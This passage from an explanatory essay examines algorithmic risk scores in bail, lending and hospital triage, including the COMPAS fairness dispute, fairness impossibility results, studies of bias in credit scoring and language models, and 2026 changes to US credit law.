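| Cases | 758,027 | 1,891 (interim) | 9,855 |
| Outcome in the main results | Missed hearing | New arrest | Missed hearing, new arrest, new violent arrest |
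| Method | Simulation from past cases | Randomized trial | Randomized trial |
| Result | Large possible gains | No gain from showing the score | Depends on the values chosen |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably how they set the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues set their algorithm's threshold to match either the number of people the judges jailed or the number of missed hearings, so their comparison tests how well each ranks defendants. The Wisconsin trial used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, so the extra false positives may come from the local threshold rather than poor ranking.

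The tools also differ. The PSA is a simple points system for use across the country. New York's algorithm could find facts that matter in combination, and it was trained on data from the same courts where researchers tested it. A model fitted to local data would probably rank local defendants better, but none of these studies compared the two tools on the same cases.

The simulation and the trials also differ in how much they delegate to the algorithm. The simulation estimates what would happen if the algorithm's ranking decided every case, whereas the trials mainly test whether advice helps a judge who is free to ignore it. Good advice doesn't help if the judge ignores it or follows it in the wrong cases.

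Finally, the Wisconsin sample is small, so its finding of no significant change doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm, which the full data might reveal. The New York study has plenty of cases, but its results for defendants whom judges had jailed still depend on assumptions.

The evidence therefore supports step 1 of the argument from accuracy for at least one well-built algorithm in one city. It doesn't show that the tools courts use are that good. A court should test a tool on local cases, with the local framework, before giving it any authority.

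### How many people should a court jail to prevent one crime?

A court with a tool as good as New York's algorithm would still need a risk threshold for detention. Stevenson and Mayson tried to find one by asking people how bad jail is. They read American law as requiring that detention prevent more harm than it causes, and that the harm to the detainee count in full because the state may not punish people before trial.

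To compare the harms, they asked survey respondents, for example, how long a stay in jail would be as bad as being burgled. Respondents had to imagine being both the detainee and the victim. The method borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that we choose principles of justice as if we didn't know what position we would have in society. It also avoids putting a dollar value on either harm.

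The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were very similar across race, gender and social class. People who had been in jail or had been victims of crime answered much like everyone else.

These answers imply an extremely high threshold. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, jailing someone for a month is worthwhile only if it is expected to prevent at least one assault, which requires being practically certain that the person would otherwise commit one. The usual formula would set the threshold at only 50% when the two harms are equal, because it counts detention as harmful only when it is needless. Stevenson and Mayson count the harm of jail to everyone in it, including those who would have committed a crime.

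Existing tools do not come close to either threshold. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, in which people in the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. The median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault, so if that were the typical offence, jail would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Detention at that level of risk would be worthwhile only if a month in jail were at most a fortieth as bad as the crime.

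New York's more accurate algorithm does little to change this. Among released defendants with the highest 1% of predicted risk, 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery before their case ended. Preventing one of those arrests would mean jailing about 21 people for their whole wait for trial instead of a month. An algorithm trained to predict violence would find a more dangerous group, and murder and rape are far worse than a typical assault, so detaining a few people might pass the test, but detaining most of those now in jail before trial would not.

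Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose danger to others justifies detention, and that detention on this ground should be rare. Yet American jails held almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on a typical day in 2017. Some were there because they couldn't afford bail, and others because a court feared they would flee, a reason for detention that the article leaves aside.

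By the same scale, jailing people to prevent missed hearings also looks hard to defend. Kleinberg and colleagues made a deliberately low estimate of the risk at which New York's judges start to jail people, and it was about 31% for the strictest group. Under the usual formula, that threshold would treat a needless detention as a little less than half as bad as a missed hearing. Even a true threshold of 50% would treat the two as equally bad, though the average stay in the city's jails was about two months. Anyone who thinks a day in jail is as bad as a burglary should want a court to use the algorithm to release people, and probably many more than the 42% in the simulation.

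### Objections to the survey

The 2.5% figure may understate the danger, because many violent offences never lead to an arrest. If only one in four did, the monthly risk would be about 10%, and a court would have to jail ten people rather than 40 to prevent one offence. Selective labels also distort the figure, because only people who are free can be rearrested. If judges had jailed the most dangerous members of the high-risk group, the rest would look safer than the group as a whole. Both points weaken the argument, but the risk would have to be many times higher to reach even 50%.

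The survey's respondents may also have misjudged how bad jail and assault are, since they were comparing imaginary events and a month in jail may be easier to picture than the lasting effects of an assault. People with real experience of jail or crime gave similar answers, which is some reassurance. The median also hides disagreement. If a large minority would much rather go to jail for a month than be assaulted, it isn't obvious that the median respondent should decide how much protection they get.

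The survey questions leave out effects on everyone else. Crime frightens neighbours, and detention separates parents from their children and costs the public money. Stevenson and Mayson expect both crime and detention to have such effects, and they don't expect them to change the main result. That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure it. Some of the harm to detainees may also be smaller than it looks, since courts often subtract time already spent in jail from a later sentence, though this doesn't help people who are never convicted.

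Some would reject the weighing altogether. If the state may never lock up a responsible adult merely to prevent a future crime, no survey result or improvement in prediction could justify doing so. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people hold this view, but they set it aside because the law already permits preventive detention and they want to know when detention meets the law's standard.

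Stevenson and Mayson find it hardest to dismiss the objection that a defendant and a victim do not deserve equal concern. If a man has credibly threatened his former partner, it can seem unjust to give a day of his liberty as much weight as a day of her safety. They reply that this objection conflicts with the presumption of innocence, since the state would be giving his welfare less weight because he is probably guilty. They suspect that courts already do this without saying so, and that it is the most likely reason American jails hold so many people before trial. An algorithm set to match judges' current detention rate would preserve that lower weight.

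## Can accuracy settle what is fair between groups?

The bail calculations so far have counted errors without breaking them down by who suffers them. Two tools could lead a court to jail the same number of people needlessly but spread those mistakes very differently between Black and white defendants. A more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes, but accuracy alone doesn't determine how they should be shared. When one group has a higher base rate than another, no realistic tool can meet every plausible standard of equal treatment, so someone has to choose between them.

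### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, the risk tool that Stevenson and Mayson used to show how rarely defendants with high scores are later arrested for violent crimes. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 and does not take race as an input. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They counted defendants who scored 5 or more as flagged.

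The reporters found that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. These percentages are the tool's *false positive rates*. The *false negative rate*, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had not flagged, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

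Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally reliable for both races. Among the people the tool flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Rates were also similar among defendants with the same score. Of those who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants were arrested again, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017).

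| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the data | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged but had no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 37% | 41% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |

Both sides were right, because they counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, the share flagged wrongly was slightly higher for white people, and this is the error rate that matters to a judge looking at a flagged defendant. But Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged anyway. ProPublica stressed the perspective of people "wrongly classified as future criminals" in its answer to Northpointe.

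Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters chose their sample. They dropped people they could not follow for two years, unless those people had already had a new arrest. This raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. Removing the extra people does not change the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and it barely changes the false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, although the base rates in the table are too high.

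### Why the standards conflict

The gap in false positive rates follows from simple arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that for any group

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*),

where *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and *m* is the false negative rate. If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. For example, suppose that 60% of the people flagged in each group have the outcome, and that the tool misses 30% of those who have it.

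| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Have the outcome | 300 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 210 |
| Missed | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 140 of 300 = 47% | 140 of 700 = 20% |

The tool makes the same number of mistakes in each group. But group A has only 300 people without the outcome, so each of them is more likely to get one of the 140 wrong flags.

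A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. One option is to flag fewer people in group A while keeping flags equally reliable. Chouldechova calculates that, in the Broward data, this would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested, up from 28%. Another option is to use a different threshold for each group, but then a flag no longer indicates the same risk in both groups. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the better choice.

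*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. It considers three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it should also get the same average score in both groups.

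The reason these conditions conflict takes only a few lines. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

*p* = *p* *y* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*.

If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, the equation can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly (*y* is 1 and *x* is 0). The theorem also applies to risk estimates made by people.

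Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two imaginary populations with the same average risk, one of which has more people at very high risk. With a single threshold, that population would still have more people jailed and a higher false positive rate.

Better prediction does reduce the harm from unequal error rates. Suppose that in both groups, a new tool's flags are right 90% of the time and it misses 10% of people with the outcome. The false positive rate in the example then falls from 47% to 10% in group A and from 20% to about 4% in group B. The gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to about 6, which means it harms far fewer people. But a person without the outcome is still 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. As long as *v* and *m* are equal across groups, that ratio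 depends only on the base rates, so extra accuracy can't change it.

### The price of parity

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked how much equality between groups would reduce public safety. They trained their own model on Broward data to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, and assumed the court would jail 30% of defendants. The safest policy is to apply one risk threshold to everybody. To meet common standards of equality, the court would have to use a different threshold for each race, and so jail some lower-risk people and release the same number of higher-risk people.

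| Standard of equality | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of each race in jail | 17% | 9% |
| Same false positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Same share in jail among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold has a cost of its own. It would jail 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who had no violent arrest, it would jail 32% and 14%. (The New York simulation kept the racial make-up of the jail population unchanged at almost no cost, but that is a much weaker demand than equal rates.)

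A court can learn from these estimates roughly what it would give up, but not whether equality is worth a 7% rise in violent crime. The single threshold is also fair in one sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard. With separate thresholds, a Black defendant might go home while an equally risky white defendant goes to jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect American courts to examine such a policy very strictly under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

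The formula linking thresholds to loss ratios strengthens the objection. A court that jailed Black defendants above a 20% risk and white defendants above 10% would be using loss ratios of 1/4 and 1/9, so it would treat a needless detention as more than twice as bad when the defendant is Black. Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that the two groups' recorded risks may not be comparable.

### When arrests misstate the risk

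Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, arrest records will distort comparisons between the groups.

Suppose police arrest three-quarters of Black offenders and half of white offenders for some crime. Then a Black defendant with a 30% risk of arrest and a white defendant with a 20% risk of arrest both have a 40% risk of offending. A court that set its thresholds at 30% and 20% would look as if it were treating the races differently, but it would be applying the same 40% threshold for offending to both. The policy would seem to sacrifice accuracy if accuracy were measured by arrests, but not if it were measured by crimes.

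Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this is largely what has happened in the debate over COMPAS. They find racial bias in the COMPAS data and report that common prediction models make it worse. In their view, fairness constraints can correct for the bias, so critics who measure a loss of accuracy are not measuring the accuracy that matters. They also say that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.

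That last point also limits their own conclusion, because without data on offending, researchers can't show that equality sacrifices nothing, only that they don't know how much it sacrifices. The direction of the error also depends on the crime. Police arrest racial minorities disproportionately for drug and traffic offences, where officers choose whom to stop. For violent crime, however, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million incidents reported to police in 16 states and found that police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but were more likely to arrest white offenders for robbery and assault. Most of that difference arose because police made fewer arrests in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims,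 and people in neighbourhoods that distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate with them.

If the same pattern held in Broward County, arrest records would understate the risk of violence from Black defendants relative to white ones, and correcting them would widen the gap between the groups. But Florida was not among the study's 16 states, and the study leaves out unreported crimes. The criticism of arrest data is therefore stronger against the general COMPAS score that ProPublica examined, which counts minor offences, than against the 7% estimate, which counts only violent ones.

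### Ways to ease the conflict

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a conflict between the social values those properties stand for. One reason is that the model may have a bad target, as in the dispute over arrest data. Fazelpour recommends checking the target and the data behind an apparent trade-off before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

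A model is usually only one part of a decision. People may correct its errors, as Allegheny County's hotline workers seem to have done, or add to them, so equal error rates in the model don't ensure that the institution treats groups equally. Effects over time also matter. For example, approving loans that people can't repay may narrow a gap between groups at first but widen it later.

Even when none of this applies, a developer can often build several models that are about equally accurate but distribute their errors differently. A court should look for the fairest of these models before it accepts any loss of safety. Fazelpour's argument is persuasive against anyone who infers directly from a graph how much safety must be given up for fairness. It does not remove the conflict that Chouldechova identified, which would remain even if every crime were recorded accurately, provided the true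 base rates differed between groups. Fazelpour accepts that some tensions between values will remain, and that a wider view can reveal new ones.

A court can also change what happens to the people it flags. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who don't reoffend equals the size of the penalty times the gap in false positive rates. In Broward, that gap was 21 percentage points. If a flag meant 60 extra days in jail, Black defendants who don't reoffend would spend about 13 more days there, on average, than white defendants who don't reoffend. If it meant two meetings with a supervision officer, the average difference would be less than half a meeting.

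Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervision in place of jail for this reason. They also suggest raising the threshold for everyone, so that the court wrongly jails fewer people of every race. They mention a randomized trial in Philadelphia in which a risk tool helped officials ease the burden on people on parole without a significant rise in reoffending. Supervision may prevent fewer crimes than jail, though. If a flag brought help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the people with a complaint would be those who needed help but whom the tool missed. In Broward it missed white defendants more often, so the tool could then be unfair to them instead.

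### What a fairness frontier shows

Once a court has chosen its target and the action it will take, it can plot the remaining trade-off between fairness and performance. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study the *Pareto frontier*, a curve that shows the best result a decision-maker can achieve at each level of fairness. The Broward estimates give two points that could lie on such a curve. Violent crime is lowest at the first, where the false positive rates differ by 18 percentage points, and about 7% higher at the second, where the rates are equal. The curve would show how much violent crime each partial step towards equal rates adds.

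The frontier also shows whether a court has to trade safety against fairness. If its present system lies inside the curve, the court could improve one or both without giving up either. Wilms and Heitz tested an existing fairness method on US census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year, and found decision rules that were more accurate than the method's at the same level of equality. If the system is already on the frontier, the court would need new information about each person, or a different kind of intervention, to improve one goal without giving up some of the other.

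Wilms and Heitz prove that the best rules use a separate threshold for each group, which may be illegal when the groups are races. Removing group membership from the data may not prevent separate thresholds, because the method they tested learned roughly separate ones without access to that information. They think this result could complicate the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

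Before drawing the curve, someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters to the decision-maker, how much each decision helps or harms the people it affects, and how to measure fairness. They might measure fairness by the gap between groups, or by how well the worse-off group does, an idea associated with Rawls. The theorem handles only one fairness measure at a time. After drawing the curve, they still have to pick a point on it.

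A poor choice of fairness measure can make a harmful policy look optimal. In one of Wilms and Heitz's invented examples, a treatment helps people who have a disease and does equal harm to people who don't, and the fairness measure is the gap between two groups' average benefit. Along most of the frontier, the best rule treats people in the better-off group only if their chance of having the disease is *below* a threshold. This narrows the gap by withholding treatment from those most likely to need it. A hospital that measured fairness by how well the worse-off group did would have no reason to do this.

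## Whose interests does a more accurate credit score serve?

Unlike a judge, who earns nothing when a defendant returns to court, a lender makes money when a borrower repays, so a more accurate credit score helps the lender first. Borrowers often gain too, because more of them can get loans and the safer ones may pay less. Other borrowers lose, and lenders usually don't consider those losses when they set the threshold for approving a loan.

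### A threshold based on profit

Suppose a lender earns 10 when a borrower repays a loan and loses 50 when a borrower defaults. If *p* is the risk of default, lending is profitable when 10(1 − *p*) exceeds 50*p*, or when *p* is below 16.7%. A false positive here is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is a loan that ends in default. The loss ratio is therefore 10/50, or 1/5.

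That ratio counts only the lender's money. If the loan buys a car that someone needs for work, the borrower might gain 10 by repaying and lose 10 by defaulting. Together, the lender and borrower gain 20 from a repaid loan and lose 60 from a default, so the limit rises to 25%. With a high-cost loan secured on the borrower's home, the borrower might gain only 5 by repaying and lose 60 by defaulting, so the limit falls to 12%.

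| Whose interests count | Gain if repaid | Loss from default | Lend if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender only | 10 | 50 | 16.7% |
| Lender and car buyer | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Lender and homeowner | 15 | 110 | 12% |

The predictions are identical in all three rows. At a 20% risk, the car loan would lose the lender 2 on average and gain the borrower 6, so the lender refuses a loan that would do more good than harm. At a 15% risk, the home-secured loan earns the lender 1 on average, so the lender approves it even though it costs the borrower an average of 4.75.

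Lenders have good reasons to avoid losses, since a bank lends out its depositors' money. A higher interest rate can also make some of the refused loans worth offering. If the car buyer with a 20% risk of default agreed to repay an extra 3, both sides would expect to gain, provided that the higher payments didn't make default more likely.

The home-secured loan is harder to defend. The borrower chose to apply, and adults can usually judge their own interests, but that defence is weaker if the borrower thinks the risk of default is 5% and the lender knows it is 15%. A more accurate score can widen this gap in knowledge unless the lender shares what it has learned.

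### Who gains from a better score

Blackwell's guarantee covers only the person making the decision, so a better score can still harm the people affected by the decision. The table shows two groups of 200 applicants, each of which gets a more accurate score. The lender keeps its 16.7% limit throughout.

| | Group refused under the old score | Group accepted under the old score |
|---|---|---|
| Old score | 20% risk for everyone | 12% risk for everyone |
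| New score | 5% for half, 35% for half | 4% for half, 20% for half |
| Change in lending | 100 people get loans | 100 people lose loans |
| Lender's gain | 700 | 200 |
| Borrowers' gain, car loans | 900 | −600 |
| Borrowers' gain, home-secured loans | 175 | 800 |

The first group is the strongest case for accurate scoring. A hundred people who were always likely to repay can now borrow, and nobody is worse off, because the lender would have refused the riskier half anyway. In the second group, the better score costs car buyers three times what it earns the lender, but with home-secured loans it protects borrowers from debts that would probably have hurt them.

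*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) looked for these effects in data on nearly 10 million American mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. It predicted default with logistic regression and then with machine learning, and compared each borrower's two risk estimates. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning.

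The economists then used a simple model of the mortgage market to estimate what lenders would do with the new predictions. According to FinRegLab's summary of the study, approvals would probably rise in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The economists report in a VoxEU column that disadvantaged groups gain in mortgage approvals and that the unequal effects appear in interest rates. The data cover only approved mortgages, so the estimates for other applicants depend on the model's assumptions.

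A machine-learning model might produce such differences by inferring a borrower's race from other facts, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation, or by better capturing complicated relationships between income, debt and default. They attribute the differences mainly to the second cause, so hiding race from the model more thoroughly would do little to prevent them.

Someone who accepts risk-based pricing could see nothing wrong with this. If riskier borrowers paid less than their defaults cost, safer borrowers would have to make up the difference, and some of them are also poor or Black. That argument is serious, but it depends on the assumption that people should bear the full cost of their own risk, even when the risk comes from low pay or a lack of family savings. Many countries reject that assumption in health insurance.

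### People with thin credit files

A credit score can also be less accurate for some people than for others. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used American credit reports and mortgage data and found that widely used scores were roughly 5% to 10% less accurate at predicting default for minority and low-income borrowers than for other borrowers.

The main cause was the data. Many of these borrowers have a *thin file*, a credit report with few past loans, so one missed payment can heavily affect the score. Years of rent payments may not appear at all. A more sophisticated model, or a separate model for each group, can't recover information that nobody recorded.

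Thin files hurt safe borrowers most when their group's average risk is above the lender's limit. In the table above, the people with a 5% risk could not get loans under the old score because the lender could not tell them apart from people with a 35% risk. The old score was calibrated, and the lender did not treat anyone differently because of race. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would remove about half the disparity in mortgage approvals.

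The strongest argument for better prediction in lending is probably that greater accuracy and fairer access can go together. But the extra data has its own risks. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that the rent and job records lenders use can stand in for characteristics such as race. Rent records could get one applicant a first mortgage but count against another because landlords in their neighbourhood report every late payment.

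### Predicting what a borrower will pay

Lenders care about more than whether a borrower defaults. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) separates the price of risk from other reasons for charging more. It examines mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that cover the lender's loss if the borrower defaults. The companies charge for this according to a grid based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Default risk therefore gives the lender no reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same cell of the grid.

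Black and Latino borrowers nonetheless paid more than other borrowers with equivalent risk. The estimated extra cost, across these mortgages and a second group insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), was more than $450 million a year. At online lenders that relied on algorithms, the disparities were similar to those at other lenders on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on FHA loans issued between 2009 and 2015. Removing the loan officer seems to have helped some borrowers without ending the disparities.

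One possible explanation is that lenders charge more when they expect a borrower not to compare offers. An algorithm could also learn to predict which borrowers won't compare. On a $300,000 mortgage, an extra 0.2 percentage points costs the borrower about $600 in the first year. A model that better predicted who would accept the higher rate would transfer more money from borrowers to lenders without helping anyone get a loan they couldn't get before.

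### When more lending does harm

If a group has too little access to credit, one remedy is to require lenders to approve the same share of applicants in every group. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), the computer scientist Lydia Liu and colleagues simulated what happens afterwards, using American credit scores. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the risk of default is below one-third.

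Suppose a group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 10% risk, 20 have a 25% risk and 60 have a 60% risk. Lenders approve the safest first.

| Lending rule | Loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the lender's profit (limit of 16.7%) | 20 | +10.5 |
| Maximise the group's average score | 40 | +14.25 |
| Approve 60% of every group | 60 | +2.25 |
| Approve 80% of every group | 80 | −9.75 |

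The profit-seeking lender makes fewer loans than would be best for the group. Under the strictest equality rule, the lender makes so many that the group ends up worse off than if it had received no loans. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing loans by their effect on borrowers. In the example, the lender would lend to the 20 people with a 25% risk of default, at some cost to itself, but not to the 60 who would probably default.

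Their model assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, so it leaves out the harm to someone who needed the loan to keep a business open. Counting that harm would justify more lending. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. Another weakness is that a lender rarely knows in advance how its decisions will affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method that learns those effects from records of what happened after an earlier system's decisions. The method can use measures of benefit other than credit scores, such as how much people save.

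### Good predictions and poor policies

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) analyze the interests of lenders and borrowers together. They use a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applications and compare men with women. In their analysis, the lender seeks profit, while a borrower gains 10 from repaying a loan, loses 5 from defaulting, and loses 1 if refused a loan they would have repaid.

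These values imply very different limits on default risk. The most accurate rule approves anyone more likely to repay than to default, so its limit is 50%. Borrowers are better off with a loan at any risk below 69%. The study sets the lender's loss from a default at only 1% of the loan, so a one-year loan at 5% interest would be profitable at any risk below 83%.

Gupta and colleagues first found the rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal treatment (approving the same share of creditworthy men and creditworthy women). They then measured the rules' effects on the lender's profit and the borrowers' welfare. The rules produced only a small range of the possible results, and many were worse than rules chosen directly for profit and welfare.

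The profit a lender gave up for fairness also depended on how the researchers defined fairness. With separate thresholds for men and women, a lender could raise the welfare of the worse-off sex nearly as high as possible and keep about 98% of its maximum profit. Eliminating the welfare gap between the sexes reduced profit to below 75% of the maximum.

The study is better evidence for its method than for any lending policy. Few lenders lose as little as 1% of a loan when a borrower defaults, and the researchers say they aren't recommending their values. Their model was right about 72% of the applicants it had not seen before, hardly better than approving everyone, since 70% of the applicants in the data count as creditworthy. But the central result doesn't depend on these details, because almost no lender or borrower would choose the loss ratio of 1 that accuracy implies.

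Gupta and colleagues also found that some randomness can make lending fairer. Suppose one rule earns the lender 100 and leaves men 4 units better off than women, while another earns 80 and leaves women 4 units better off than men. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average profit of 90 and no expected gap between men and women. In practice, the researchers would randomise mostly among applicants close to the threshold, whose risks are nearly the same. An applicant who lost the draw might still find the decision hard to accept, and the researchers say lenders would have to explain clearly when and why they use chance.

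### Language models and loan applications

A language model can read bank statements and letters that a conventional credit score ignores, which might help people with little credit history. It can also respond to details that have nothing to do with repayment. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave several open models loan applications that were identical except for an indication of the applicant's race. On average, the models were less likely to approve minority applicants or offered them worse terms, and the gaps were larger than those in historical lending data. Lenders don't normally let a language model decide alone, as the study acknowledges, but similar biases could be harder to notice inside a larger system.

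Newer models have shown bias earlier in the process, when a mortgage application is being prepared. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on this work. The researchers added deposits to a bank statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked the models whether the money came from abroad. Seven models classified deposits from people with English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases, and deposits from people with other names far more often. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the bias but didn't remove it. If a lender asks for extra paperwork about foreign money, an applicant who receives money from relatives with Chinese names could face delays before any model estimates the risk of default.

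Checking only a model's final decisions could miss some biases. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) had a model approve or deny a mortgage and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. The decisions looked fair, but the model's internal workings were biased. A small change in the prompt or the threshold might then make the decisions biased too.

### American credit law in December 2026

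The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main federal law against discrimination in lending. It covers race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics, so an American lender could not use the separate thresholds for men and women in the German example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the act through a rule called Regulation B.

For decades, a lender could violate Regulation B unintentionally if a practice disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender could not justify it. This test is known as *disparate impact*. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed it and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact claims. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using the test in its own supervision and enforcement. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes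 Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) explains that a lender using a neutral factor such as rent history now breaks the rule only if it intentionally designs or uses that factor as a proxy for a characteristic such as race.

The change took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair-housing groups and two companies had sued in May, arguing that the act itself allows disparate-impact claims, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

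Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under that act but has never ruled on whether ECOA permits them, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). For car loans and credit cards, the new rule removes an important reason to look for a fairer model that predicts equally well, because lenders no longer face penalties under federal credit rules for not looking. They may still adopt such a model if they find one.

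Applicants still have a right to an explanation. A lender that refuses credit must give specific and accurate reasons, and telling an applicant that their score was too low is not enough. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender has to say so, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant.

In 2022, the CFPB said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that these duties apply equally to complex algorithms, and that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving accurate reasons. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the withdrawal did not change the act, the regulation or its official interpretation, so the duty to give reasons still applies. But the CFPB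 said it would not prioritize enforcing the withdrawn guidance.

The duty could be hard to meet with language models, which can give a fluent explanation that leaves out what changed the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for such omissions using two versions of a loan application that differ in a single respect. If the difference changes the decision and the model's explanation omits it, a refusal letter based on that explanation would be inaccurate.

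From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show rejected applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The rules cover loan servicing and debt collection as well, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An applicant refused because of someone else's unpaid bill could get the record corrected, but an applicant with accurate records and a 20% risk would still be above the lender's limit of 16.7%, even if the loan would do more good than harm.

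## What happens when a risk score decides who gets care first?

Triage depends on ranking patients because a hospital with one free intensive-care bed can give it to only one of them. Moving one patient up the list moves another down, whereas a lender can approve every applicant whose risk is below its limit. Survival predictions can improve the ranking, but only after the hospital has decided what it wants to achieve with the bed.

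### Three patients and one bed

A hospital could try to save the most lives or the most years of life. It could treat the sickest patient first, because that person is least able to wait. Or it could give everybody an equal chance by drawing lots, because each patient has a life to lose. Suppose three patients need the bed tonight, and a model's predictions for them are exactly right.

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with the bed | Years left if they survive |
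|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 50% | 85% | 50 |
| 55-year-old | 2% | 22% | 25 |
| 70-year-old | 10% | 70% | 10 |

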